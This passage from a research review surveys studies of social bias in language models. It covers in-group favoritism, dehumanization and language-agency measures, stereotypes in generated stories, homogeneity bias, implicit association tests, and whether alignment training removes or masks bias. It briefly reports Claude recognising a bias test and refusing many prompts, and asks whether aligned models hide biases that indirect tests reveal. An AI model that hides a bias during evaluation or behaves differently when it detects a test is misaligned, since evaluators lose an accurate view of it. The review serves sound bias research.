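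*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) separated the effect of a label from the effect of experience. Chen put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. Each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. In one version the agent couldn't keep any points for itself, and in the other it could keep as many as it liked.

When giving points away did not reduce an agent's own, the label alone had a large effect in most of the fifteen OpenAI models. GPT-5.4, for example, gave its own group 9.2 points more than the other group. When agents could keep points, the effect in these models typically fell from about 6 points to about 2. After agents then watched each group favor its own members for ten rounds, the effect grew by between 3.5 and 8 points in eleven of the models. Agents also favored strangers with their group's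 label. But the agents were copying what they had seen their group do. When Chen wrote a history in which both groups shared equally, the favoritism nearly disappeared, and when the agent's own group favored the other side, it reversed.

With only a group label, the newest models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) split the points evenly when giving was free and almost evenly when it had a cost. But GPT-6 Astra did favor one group after reading a scripted history of strong favoritism.

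These results come from models sharing points, not attributing emotions, but they bear on the persona studies in two ways. A model gives up nothing when it rates a stranger's sadness, and Chen found that labels have an exaggerated effect under that condition. Current models may also not show a persona gap like the one in Llama 3.1 8B, although "Palestinian" carries associations from the training text that "Blue" does not.

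Chen's design could be adapted to emotions. After ten rounds, a researcher could describe the same event happening to a stranger from each group and ask the model how likely each stranger is to feel guilt, contempt, joy and anger. The two groups would have no stereotypes attached, like the dot-estimators that Enock and colleagues created, so any difference in the answers would have to come from the group label or the history of the rounds.

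## Agency, inner life and variety in the text models write about groups

People often ask chatbots for reference letters, biographies and stories, but rarely ask them to rate a stranger's sadness. In such texts, the model supplies most of what the people described do, think and feel. A request for a story also looks less like a test of bias than a request for a rating does, and models' answers can shift when a prompt resembles such a test. However, stories are harder to score than ratings because they don't come with a number.

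### Scoring text for dehumanization

Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020) made an early attempt to measure dehumanization in text by computer. In *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, they took four components of dehumanization from social psychology, devised measures for each, and applied them to what the *New York Times* wrote about gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people between 1986 and 2015.

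| Component | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| Negative evaluation | How pleasant the words in a paragraph about the group are; whether the verbs imply a good or bad view of the group; how pleasant the 500 words most similar to the group's name are |
| Denial of agency | How often the group is the subject of a verb that implies control, such as "search" rather than "wait"; how powerful the 500 most similar words sound |
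| Moral disgust | How similar the group's name is to words such as "sin" and "pervert" |
| Vermin metaphor | How similar the group's name is to words such as "rats" and "cockroaches" |

A program measures this similarity by turning each word into a list of numbers based on the words around it. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, so a group's name can end up close to "vermin" even if the newspaper never calls anyone vermin. In 2015, the words closest to "gay" included "couples" and "marriage", while those closest to "homosexual" included "pedophilia" and "bestiality".

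These measures can't separate a writer's attitude from the topic. A 1991 paragraph about a student who had stabbed a gay man to death scored only 0.364 for pleasantness, on a scale from 0 to 1, though reporting a murder isn't hostile to the victim. A 2003 paragraph scored 0.777 because of the pleasant words "supported" and "marriage", though it reported that only two of the seven politicians at an event clearly supported gay marriage. The measures also treat quoted remarks like the newspaper's own words. Mendelsohn and colleagues kept the quotations on purpose, since a newspaper chooses whom to quote. Likewise, war and insults in a language model's story about a refugee family would lower its score, however fully the story described the family's feelings.

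The agency measure is also weak evidence of how much mind a text attributes to a group. Psychologists cited by Mendelsohn and colleagues distinguish the abilities to feel, act and think, but the verb list mostly captures the ability to act. It rates the subject of "attack" as high in agency and the subject of "doubt" as low, even though a dog can attack and doubting takes thought. A text full of a group's doubts would therefore appear to deny its members agency. Mendelsohn and colleagues called it "extraordinarily challenging" to detect automatically how much thought a writer attributes to someone.

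### Achieving and caring

Most later work on agency in models' writing concerns language agency, which is how much a text describes a person as achieving and leading rather than helping and caring. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) introduced LABE (Language Agency Bias Evaluation), a test that compares language agency across groups. Its 5,400 prompts ask for 2,400 biographies, 2,400 reference letters and 600 reviews of professors. Each prompt gives a name, race and gender, so one might ask for a reference letter for Keisha, a 30-year-old Black female chef.

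To build a classifier that could tell the two kinds of sentence apart, Wan and Chang had ChatGPT rewrite sentences from Wikipedia biographies in two versions, one about achievement and one about service to others. Two people checked the labels, and Wan and Chang used the resulting 3,724 sentences to train and test the classifier. It labelled 92 percent of the test sentences correctly, compared with 47 percent for a method that looked for words from existing lists. A text's score is the percentage of achieving sentences minus the percentage of caring ones, so a letter with 60 percent achieving and 40 percent caring sentences scores 20.

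These are the average scores for the professor reviews, written by models that are now old:

| Professor | ChatGPT 3.5 | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | -28 | -4 | -11 |
| White woman | -34 | -11 | -18 |
| Black man | -36 | -16 | -29 |
| Black woman | -39 | -24 | -40 |
| Hispanic man | -23 | -19 | -23 |
| Hispanic woman | -34 | -29 | -29 |
| Asian man | -24 | -12 | -5 |
| Asian woman | -32 | -20 | -27 |

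Across the three models and three kinds of text, Black women had the lowest score in five of the nine combinations and Hispanic women in the other four. Within each race, women always scored lower than men. But some differences between the lowest groups were tiny. In ChatGPT's biographies, for example, Black women scored about half a point lower than Hispanic women.

Wan and Chang conclude that models write with more gender bias than people do, but their evidence is mixed. In the professor reviews, the gap between men and women was 2 points when students wrote them and 7 to 12 points when models did. In the biographies, the gap was 10 points in the human-written ones, larger than in ChatGPT's or Llama 3's. They had no collection of human-written reference letters, so they used letters that language models had written from detailed biographical information.

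Wan and Chang also tried to remove the bias by instructing the models to show no bias in language agency across gender or race. They measured bias as the variance of the groups' scores, which is 0 when all groups score the same. The instruction reduced the average variance by 40 percent in Llama 3, but increased it slightly in ChatGPT and by about a quarter in Mistral. ChatGPT sometimes overcorrected. In its professor reviews, White women's scores went from 6 points below White men's to 17 points above. Wan and Chang suggest that the models may not have understood what fairness in language agency means, and the instruction did not define the term.

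A low score can harm a job applicant, but it is weak evidence that a model attributes less mind to her. The classifier sorts every sentence into one of two kinds, so each sentence about caring lowers the score. A letter describing a nurse's remorse over a mistake and her compassion for the patient's family would probably score lower than one listing a manager's sales figures, though the nurse's letter describes a richer inner life. In the terms used for stereotypes, LABE found that models tend to emphasize women's warmth and men's competence.

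### Who mentors and who needs help

Stories can also give some people power over others. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 stories from five models from 2023: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The prompts identified characters only as American, without mentioning race or gender. Half the prompts gave one character more power than the other, as in a story about a star student who mentors a struggling student. The researchers then estimated the characters' race from their first names.

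Their subordination ratio is a group's share of the characters in the weaker role divided by its share in the stronger one. A ratio of 1 means that the group is equally common in both roles. For example, the five models wrote 75,000 school stories with unequal roles. They named the struggling student Maria in 13,580 stories, or about 18 percent, and the star student Maria in 364, or about 0.5 percent. The ratio for the name Maria is therefore about 37.

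| Name | Star student | Struggling student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.5 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.6 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Jamal | 40 | 211 | 5 |
| Priya | 52 | 21 | 0.4 |
| Amari | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |

Very large ratios usually come from a small count in the stronger role. Juan's ratio would have been half as large if the models had named twelve more star students Juan. Amari and Priya are exceptions to the pattern, but only PaLM 2 used these names for star students. In stories about work, Priya was in the weaker role 490 times and never in the stronger one.

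In stories without unequal roles, the models seldom used names associated with minorities. In school stories of this kind, Sarah appeared 11,699 times and Maria 550 times. Hispanic characters thus appeared mostly as people who needed help. In one of Claude 2.0's stories, John tutors Maria, who has just moved from Mexico and is struggling in Spanish class, although Spanish is her native language.

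Such stories portray Maria as less competent than John, but they don't necessarily give her fewer emotions. Many of the weaker characters respond emotionally to help. Priya is grateful to the colleague who trains her, and Jamal, an unemployed father of three, is amazed at what a social worker has done for him. Gratitude is a complex emotion, and a character who receives help is expected to show it. A count of complex emotions might therefore be higher for the weaker characters.

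Newer models still attach social positions to groups when they write stories. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write more than 650,000 stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave one fact about the main character, such as "a person with a low income", and one of 36 situations, such as looking for a job or dealing with an illness. Three other models then recorded the character's other traits from each story, including education, religion and occupation.

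Le Jeune and colleagues looked for traits that occurred together at least twice as often as they would by chance. For example, if 10 percent of all characters were artists, at least 20 percent of non-binary characters would have to be artists for the association to count. They found 1,580 such associations. People in the United Kingdom rated 784 of them and judged 118 to be harmful stereotypes. All 23 models gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts unusually often, and nine of them placed Jewish characters in business, finance or law. Even the least biased models produced between 20 and 30 harmful associations.

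Some of these associations resemble the stories about Maria. Fourteen models gave characters from South or Central America only a basic education unusually often. But twelve models did the same for Christian characters and fourteen for heterosexual ones, so a model may associate little schooling with a group for reasons other than low status. The harmful associations varied more by language than the harmless ones. For example, the stories linked Muslim characters with being immigrants in all ten languages, but linked low income with being Muslim in only five.

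*StereoTales* records facts about characters' lives, but a character's job or schooling doesn't show how complex their emotions are. The published stories could still help answer the question about emotions, because they use the same 36 situations for every group. A researcher could count how often characters from each group feel guilt, contempt, joy and anger when they lose a job or fall ill.

### Sameness within a group

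People tend to see members of low-status groups as more alike than members of high-status groups, even when they belong to a low-status group themselves. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) tested whether a model's writing has the same pattern, known as homogeneity bias. They had ChatGPT 3.5 write 52,000 texts of about 30 words each, including stories, biographies and character descriptions, about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women.

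They measured how alike two texts are by turning each into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. In reality, a program produces hundreds of numbers that have no simple meaning. For illustration, suppose there are only three, which show how much a text concerns adversity, family and leisure:

| Invented text | Adversity | Family | Leisure |
|---|---|---|---|
| She overcame prejudice to give her children a better life. | 4 | 3 | 0 |
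| She raised two sons through years of hardship. | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| She takes her sister fishing every summer. | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The measure, called cosine similarity, multiplies the matching numbers in two lists, adds the results and divides the total by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 5 for all three texts here. The first two texts score (4 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 0 × 0) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. The first and third score 0.36, and the second and third 0.48. The three pairs average 0.60. If another group's texts averaged 0.90, the model would be portraying that group's members as more alike.

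Lee and colleagues made this comparison for all 124,750 pairs among the 500 texts that each prompt produced. Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations, texts about Asian Americans by 0.31 and texts about Hispanic Americans by 0.18. If the similarities follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans roughly 60 percent of the time. The racial differences appeared with all seven methods of turning texts into numbers. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.04 standard deviations, and among Asian and White Americans, the direction of the gender difference depended on the method.

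Part of the racial difference arose because ChatGPT wrote about hardship more often when the person belonged to a minority. But when Lee and colleagues analyzed texts about hardship separately from texts about other subjects, the difference remained in both sets.

Models' answers also tend to be less varied than people's, whichever group they are answering for. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared answers from 3,200 people with those of four models, including GPT-4, told to answer as members of the same groups. The 16 identities covered race, gender, age and disability, and some questions concerned politics or what life is like for the group in the United States. The models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every identity, including White people, men and people without disabilities. When Wang and colleagues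 raised a setting that makes a model choose less likely words, GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

The same study also gives a reason to be cautious about the persona prompts used in earlier work on emotions. Wang and colleagues asked people to answer as members of groups they did not belong to. On the question about life in the United States, the models' answers for non-binary people, people with impaired vision and White people were closer to outsiders' imitations than to the groups' own answers in most comparisons. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see crowds at the border. The likely cause is that writers mention a person's identity most often when describing someone else.

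A fair test of homogeneity bias therefore has to measure whether models understate the variety within some groups more than others. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, had 126 Americans answer six questions about themselves, such as what they value and how they spend an average day. They gave the same questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek 2.5, which answered as people of the same races. The table shows how varied the answers were when the models were given only the person's race. The scores are higher than the published formula allows, so only the comparison between groups is meaningful.

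| Group | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.92 | 1.68 |
| Black | 1.88 | 1.39 |
| Hispanic | 1.97 | 1.19 |
| Asian | 1.86 | 1.11 |
| Native American | 1.91 | 1.10 |

People's answers were about equally varied in every group. The models' answers were less varied than people's for all five groups, but the gap was much smaller for White people. Some of this difference may come from models repeating the label they were given. Words such as "heritage", "salsa" and "abuela" (grandmother) distinguished the models' Hispanic personas from their White ones, while the words that distinguished real Hispanic participants included "technical", "science" and "god".

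### Does sameness mean less mind?

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call the models' portrayals dehumanizing because the portrayals leave out the ordinary and contradictory parts of people's lives. Part of their evidence is a measure of how far each sentence departs in meaning from the one before. The models' personas for most minorities scored lower than their White personas on this measure, but their Hispanic personas scored higher (1.23 against 1.19). The portrayals were also flattering. On an automated rating of tone from -1 to 1, the models' Hispanic personas averaged 0.81, while Hispanic participants' own answers averaged 0.48.

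The similarity of a set of stories doesn't show whether each person in them is described as having a mind. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the two most similar stories about African American men both describe a compassionate man who defies stereotypes and inspires other people. Hundreds of stories like these would make African American men seem interchangeable, but each man in them would have compassion, a secondary emotion. Stories about White men could be more varied, covering fishing, football and car repair, without mentioning any feelings.

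Portraying members of a group as alike comes closer to Haslam's machine form of dehumanization, in which people seem cold and interchangeable. But the minority personas that models write are, if anything, too warm. Lee and colleagues' results are good evidence that ChatGPT 3.5 treated minorities as less individual, but give little reason to think it attributed fewer emotions to them.

In *CASPER in the Machine*, Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) directly measure how much inner life a story gives a character, using eight pairs of opposites from literary theory. One pair covers whether the story makes a character's thoughts, emotions and motives clear or leaves them hidden. Another covers whether the character has several conflicting traits or only one or two. Llama 70B applies these categories to the main character of each story, a task closer to the one Mendelsohn and colleagues found so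 difficult in 2020.

Brei and colleagues used the method to compare 200 stories by people with 4,400 stories by eight models. They did not compare characters from different social groups, so a simple character may only reflect how a model writes fiction in general.

Even expert readers often disagree about these categories. When Brei and colleagues had experts classify 100 stories, their agreement was 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a small difference between groups would be hard to detect. A story can also leave out a character's thoughts without implying that he has none. A thriller, for example, may hide a murderer's thoughts because he has been planning the crime for years.

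## Indirect tests: word associations, dialects, faces and reasoning effort

Indirect tests use tasks that are shorter than stories and easier to score. A researcher has a model sort words or choose between two people many times, then infers from the answers what the model associates with each group.

Researchers turned to these tests because aligned models had become good at answering direct questions. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 a standard set of questions that don't contain enough information to answer. One question asks which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, didn't work hard enough to keep their job. GPT-4 correctly declined to pick anyone 98 percent of the time.

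Psychologists faced the same difficulty with people, who often give egalitarian answers on questionnaires. The Implicit Association Test gets around this by measuring how fast people sort words, as in the study of Belgian and North African names. Harvard psychologist Mahzarin Banaji sees a close parallel in AI. She says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs* that developers are building "a more implicit, less publicly accessible system" beneath an explicit one. The tests of language models can't confirm this directly, because they record only what the models write.

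### Sorting words between two groups

Bai and colleagues turned the human test into a single prompt. It contains a shuffled list of words and two labels that stand for two groups, such as "girl" and "boy" or "Julia" and "Ben". The model has to write one of the labels after each word. Half of the words fit a stereotype of one group, and half fit a stereotype of the other. In one answer, GPT-4 sorted fourteen school subjects like this:

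| | Humanities | Sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Girl | English, humanities, music, arts, literature | biology, chemistry |
| Boy | philosophy, history | physics, astronomy, engineering, math, geology |

The score is

bias = N(girl, humanities) / N(girl) + N(boy, sciences) / N(boy) − 1

where N(girl, humanities) is the number of humanities subjects that the model paired with "girl", and N(girl) is the number of all subjects that it paired with "girl". Here the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. A fully stereotyped answer scores 1, an answer with no pattern scores 0, and a fully reversed one scores -1.

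Bai and colleagues tested eight aligned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21. The largest biases concerned race, although the models showed none against Asian or Hispanic names. The models favored gay people. Larger models tended to have higher bias scores.

GPT-4 reached the maximum bias score of 1 in one answer about race, where it paired eight pleasant words with "white" and eight unpleasant ones with "black". This is weak evidence about how much mind it attributes to each group. The words it paired with "black" included "agony" and "painful", and those it paired with "white" included "pleasure" and "joyful". Pain and pleasure both belong to experience in the survey by Gray and colleagues, so GPT-4 associated both groups with feeling. Another of the 21 tests has "guilt"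 in its name, but it concerns guilt for crimes, not the emotion.

To find out whether such associations affect decisions, Bai and colleagues paired each word test with a decision task. The model first writes short profiles of two people, for example a married couple called Julia and Ben. It then recommends who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. A decision counts as 1 if it disadvantages the marginalized group and 0 if it does the reverse, so an unbiased model would average 0.5.

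The models again showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but the bias was weaker. GPT-4 tended to recommend White candidates for executive jobs and Black candidates for secretarial ones. The models refused about 20 percent of the decision tasks but none of the word tests.

Bai and colleagues also gave GPT-4 both tasks in one prompt. Each additional point on the association score multiplied the odds of a decision against the marginalized group by about 2.7. For example, a 50 percent chance of such a decision at a score of 0 would rise to about 73 percent at a score of 1. However, GPT-4 had already sorted the words when it made each decision, so it may partly have been staying consistent with what it had just written.

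### Competence, sociability and morality

A later test splits bias into the dimensions that psychologists use for stereotypes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MIST*, had eight models sort ten words at a time between two groups. Five of the words were positive and five negative, and all ten concerned either competence, sociability or morality. These are the average scores of the three models that answered most of the prompts in a usable form:

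| Model | Competence | Sociability | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | -0.01 | 0.42 | -0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | -0.06 | 0.37 | -0.01 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | -0.06 | 0.34 | 0.07 |

The averages near 0 come from very uneven answers. Claude's morality scores had a standard deviation of 0.97 on a scale from -1 to 1, so nearly all of them must have been close to one of the two extremes. Claude usually gave almost all the moral words to one group and almost all the immoral ones to the other, and the favored group changed often enough for the scores to cancel out. They could also cancel out because Li and colleagues counted women as the advantaged group and men as a disadvantaged one.

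The sociability scores are also hard to interpret, because the words for low sociability include "pensive", "contemplative" and "independent". A model that pairs "pensive" with Hiroshi and "talkative" with Olivia gets a higher bias score, even though calling Hiroshi pensive attributes more thought to him.

In a second task, the model thinks of a group, describes an object such as a chair or a bridge, and labels its own sentence as comedy or tragedy. The results of both tasks concern how favorably the model portrays a group. Li and colleagues present the tasks as tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, but neither includes a question about what anyone thinks or feels.

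### Dialects

The way people speak can reveal their background without anyone naming it. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, asked ten models, including GPT-5 Mini and Llama 3.1 70B, to sort ten adjectives between two writers. One wrote in standard German and the other in one of seven dialects, such as Bavarian. Some prompts only named the dialect, while others showed a passage from a dialect edition of Wikipedia next to the same passage in standard German.

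All ten models associated dialect writers with negative adjectives. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, associated them with words for a lack of education. In surveys, Germans tend to describe dialect speakers as friendly, but the models associated them with unfriendliness. The models also made biased decisions. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, consistently recommended dialect writers for jobs that require less education.

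Models showed more bias when a prompt named the dialect than when it gave text written in it. Earlier studies of race had found the reverse, with little bias when a prompt named the group and more when the prompt only hinted at it. Developers may have trained models less against biased answers about named dialects, which may also explain the open ratings of Straattaal.

Some of the adjectives are close to the traits Haslam uses to define humanness. He counts refinement and self-control as uniquely human, and "uncultured" suggests a lack of refinement, while "temperamental" suggests a lack of self-control. "Curious", which the test links with standard German, is one of his human nature traits. The results would be evidence of dehumanization if Bui and colleagues' adjectives were equally flattering. But "uncultured" and "temperamental" are also unflattering, so a general bias against dialect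 writers would produce the same results.

### Faces

Training against stereotypes may have had even less effect on how models judge faces. People readily judge strangers' characters from their faces, although these judgments have little or no basis in reality. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, tested whether models do the same. They used pairs of computer-generated faces from earlier research, in which psychologists had used ratings of many faces to work out which features make a face look competent or trustworthy. Each pair showed two versions of the same face, one with more of these features.

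The models had to choose which of the two people was more competent. In a separate experiment, they recommended one of the two as a university president, a startup founder to invest in, or the manager of a retirement portfolio. The table shows how often each model chose the face that people would usually rate as more competent. Random choices would give 50 percent.

| Model | More competent | Recommended |
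|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 89% |

Lehr and colleagues estimate from earlier ratings that people would choose the expected face about 63 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because those people rated one face at a time. Part of the gap may also arise because people disagree with one another, while the researchers repeatedly asked a single model the same thing.

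GPT-4o also picked the less trustworthy-looking face as the person more likely to be a serial killer, a human trafficker or a fraudster in 69 percent of trials. When shown photographs of macaques, it said the monkey that people had rated as nicer was more trustworthy in 66 percent of trials.

These choices don't show bias against any social group, since both faces in a pair belong to the same invented person. They also concern competence and trustworthiness, and looking competent doesn't necessarily make a person seem to feel more. The study is relevant here mainly because it suggests that training against stereotypes is narrow. GPT-4 declined to say which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, hadn't worked hard enough, but the later GPT-4o readily picked which of two faces was lazier.

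### Reasoning effort

The human test measures how long a person takes to answer. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, used a comparable measure for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in that reasoning.

The prompt lists names for men and women and words for career and family. It then gives a rule, such as "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family", and asks for the category of one name, such as Steve. In the other condition, the rule pairs men with family and women with career. The right answer follows from the rule in both conditions, so the model doesn't have to choose a stereotype. In Lee and Lai's illustration, a model uses 64 tokens to put Steve under career and 192 to put him under family.

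Lee and Lai ran ten such tests on five models. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53 percent more tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association, and the difference was significant in nine of the ten. DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller differences in eight tests. In seven tests, including all those about race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens when the rule followed the usual association.

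Claude's reasoning suggests that it often recognized the test. It mentioned the "IAT" in about 16 percent of its answers, and nearly all of its reasoning mentioned bias. It also refused 21 percent of the prompts, mostly those with the stereotyped pairing, whereas o3-mini mostly refused those that went against the stereotype. Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main results. They could not explain Claude's reversal by its awareness of the test, because Claude mentioned the test more often in the condition where it used fewer tokens.

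A rule that contradicts most of a model's training text may take more reasoning to follow, so the extra tokens need not come from prejudice. All five models also used more tokens when the rule paired flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones.

Reasoning can also change a model's answers. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran Bai and colleagues' word test on fifteen stereotypes with and without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 with reasoning turned on. OpenAI's o3, which always reasons, scored 0.13, while GPT-4.1, which never does, scored 0.41. Reasoning made almost no difference to the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3.

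Apsel and Jones then replaced the groups with neutral words such as "cause", which usually comes before something bad, and "restore", which usually comes before something good. Reasoning did not weaken these associations in any model. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning gives some models a chance to apply values from their training, which cover racial stereotypes but not the word "cause". This would also fit the face results, in which GPT-5 chose the expected face more often than GPT-4o even though GPT-5 reasons. If so, a low score on a familiar test may reflect how well a model recognizes the stereotype being tested.

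### Knowing a stereotype or acting on it

Suppose someone who rejects gender stereotypes has to write "Julia" or "Ben" next to each of the words "wedding" and "office". He will probably guess which answer is expected and put Julia next to "wedding". This shows that he knows the stereotype, but not that he would turn Julia down for an office job. A model's answers may likewise reflect only which words people associate with which group.

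*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* provides the strongest evidence for this objection. In its version of the word test, seven models sorted 75 Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents between a name such as Mohamed and a name such as Thomas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, while Qwen3 30B scored 0.05. But many Straattaal words do come from the languages of migrant families, so pairing "doekoe" (money) with Mohamed could reflect facts about the Dutch language.

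The researchers then gave a shorter version of the test to 40 Dutch speakers, who averaged 0.84. In 100 of the 160 tests, participants gave every Straattaal word to the name with a migration background and every standard Dutch word to the other name. The researchers concluded that participants had probably noticed the two kinds of words and deliberately applied one rule to all of them. The word test therefore seems to measure considered answers in people, unlike the timed test that inspired it.

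The study also gives some reason to doubt Banaji's picture of two systems. People's scores on the timed test were only weakly related to their open ratings of Straattaal and standard Dutch (a correlation of 0.19), whereas models with higher scores on the word test tended to give more stereotyped ratings (0.58). This would be expected if both tasks draw on the same associations. The two measures could still diverge for ethnic groups, which models may rate more guardedly.

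Psychologists have a similar dispute about the human test. Apsel and Jones describe a growing view that people's scores reflect how often they have encountered two ideas together, whatever they personally believe.

Bai and colleagues reply that the associations in GPT-4 predicted its decisions, and the German study also found bias in both kinds of task. This answers part of the objection, because recommending a person for a job goes beyond naming a stereotype. But the decision tasks also force a choice. The model has to assign Julia and Ben to one workshop each, using only the profiles it has just invented. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 about one person at a time, its decisions were less biased. It answered yes for women studying science 91 percent of the time, and for women studying the humanities 100 percent.

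In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) agree with research on people that it is more useful to ask when indirect measures predict behavior than whether they do. They also point out that a model with no such associations might be unable to recognize a stereotype, so a score of 0 isn't necessarily the goal. The evidence so far suggests that models rely on these associations when they must choose between two people and have little other information. It is much less informative about how a model treats someone whose work or circumstances it can read about.

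### Word lists for humanness

None of these tests has models assign secondary and primary emotions to groups, but Bai and colleagues' prompt could be used for this with only its words changed. The labels could be typical names from two countries, A and B. The easiest way to score the answers would be to follow Apsel and Jones and use the share of each kind of word that goes to each group. The score would then be the share of secondary emotions the model gives to A minus the share of primary emotions it gives to A.

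As in tests on people, the researcher has to hold the desirability of the emotions constant, for example by running the test once with only desirable emotions and once with only undesirable ones. The table shows how two imaginary models would sort lists of eight secondary and eight primary emotions. In the first row, only the secondary emotions are desirable, so preference alone produces a score of 0.5.

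| Emotions in the list | The model | Secondary given to A | Primary given to A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind secondary, unkind primary | Prefers A | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| All kind | Prefers A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| All unkind | Prefers A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All kind | Links A with secondary emotions | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| All unkind | Links A with secondary emotions | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |

With separate lists, a model that only favors one group scores 0 on both. A model that links A with secondary emotions scores 0.5 on both, even though on the second list this means attributing more contempt and arrogance to A.

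A test that compares agency with experience needs the same care, because planning and self-control sound more flattering than hunger and pain. The researcher could include "scheming" among the agency words and "pleasure" among the experience words, and again sort the words by how flattering they are.

The researcher could also let the model answer "both". People from either country can feel hope and contempt, so "both" is the correct answer for every emotion, and a model that has only learned a stereotype would not have to repeat it. If the model still attributed regret only to people from A, that would be better evidence than any forced choice that it tends not to attribute regret to people from B.

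## Does alignment training remove the difference or hide it?

GPT-4 avoided stereotypes when asked directly, but not when it had to sort words between two groups. This doesn't show that alignment training hid a prejudice, because the base model might have answered the same way. The table shows what researchers would find by testing a model before and after alignment training if the training removed a difference between groups, hid it or created a new one.

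| Effect of training | Direct answers | Indirect tests | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Difference disappears | Difference disappears | Difference disappears |
| Masking | Difference disappears | Difference remains | Difference remains |
| Creation | New difference may appear | New difference may appear | New difference may appear |

Internal states are the lists of numbers that a model computes for each word as it processes a text. Traces of a stereotype in these numbers are weak evidence on their own that alignment training has hidden the stereotype rather than removed it, since a model has to recognize a stereotype to avoid it. Researchers also need to show that the traces affect what the model writes.

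Nearly all the studies that compare models before and after alignment concern stereotypes, such as the link between women and family. None measured whether a model attributes less mind or fewer secondary emotions to a human group.

### Testing a model during training

In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the base versions of two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and tested them after every 100 steps of alignment training. The training used pairs of answers and raised the probability of the one that people had judged less harmful.

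In the indirect test, the model filled the blanks in sentences such as "___ relates to career as ___ relates to family" with two names from a shuffled list of ten. An answer counted as stereotyped only if both names fit the stereotype. In the direct test, the model rated how strongly it agreed with the same kind of sentence about men and women. Other sentences concerned race, age and disability.

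Stereotyped answers to the direct test became rarer as training went on, and almost disappeared in the 3B model, while the indirect scores stayed roughly the same. Masking would produce this pattern, but so could the scoring. A model with no stereotypes could score 0 on the direct test by answering "neutral" to every question. In the indirect test it has to pick names, and it would score 0.5 if it always picked one man and one woman in random order.

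This matters for the six large aligned models that Zhao and colleagues also tested. For race, their indirect scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.46 and their direct scores from 0.00 to 0.01, but this apparent gap may not be real. The evidence of a gap is more convincing for gender and occupation, where indirect scores ranged from 0.73 to 1.00 and direct scores from 0.00 to 0.55.

Direct answers can also look unbiased without any alignment training. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B scored only 0.03 on the direct test, while the aligned version averaged 0.21 across the six stereotypes. The base model may have failed to answer some of the rating questions, but it showed little open bias that alignment could have hidden.

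*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed models over a much longer period, using more than 780 saved versions from different stages of training. The study measured which of two sentences a model assigned a higher probability, for example that Italy is full of "lazy" people or of "diligent" ones. In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply during the first 7 percent of the initial training on text and then changed little, even during alignment.

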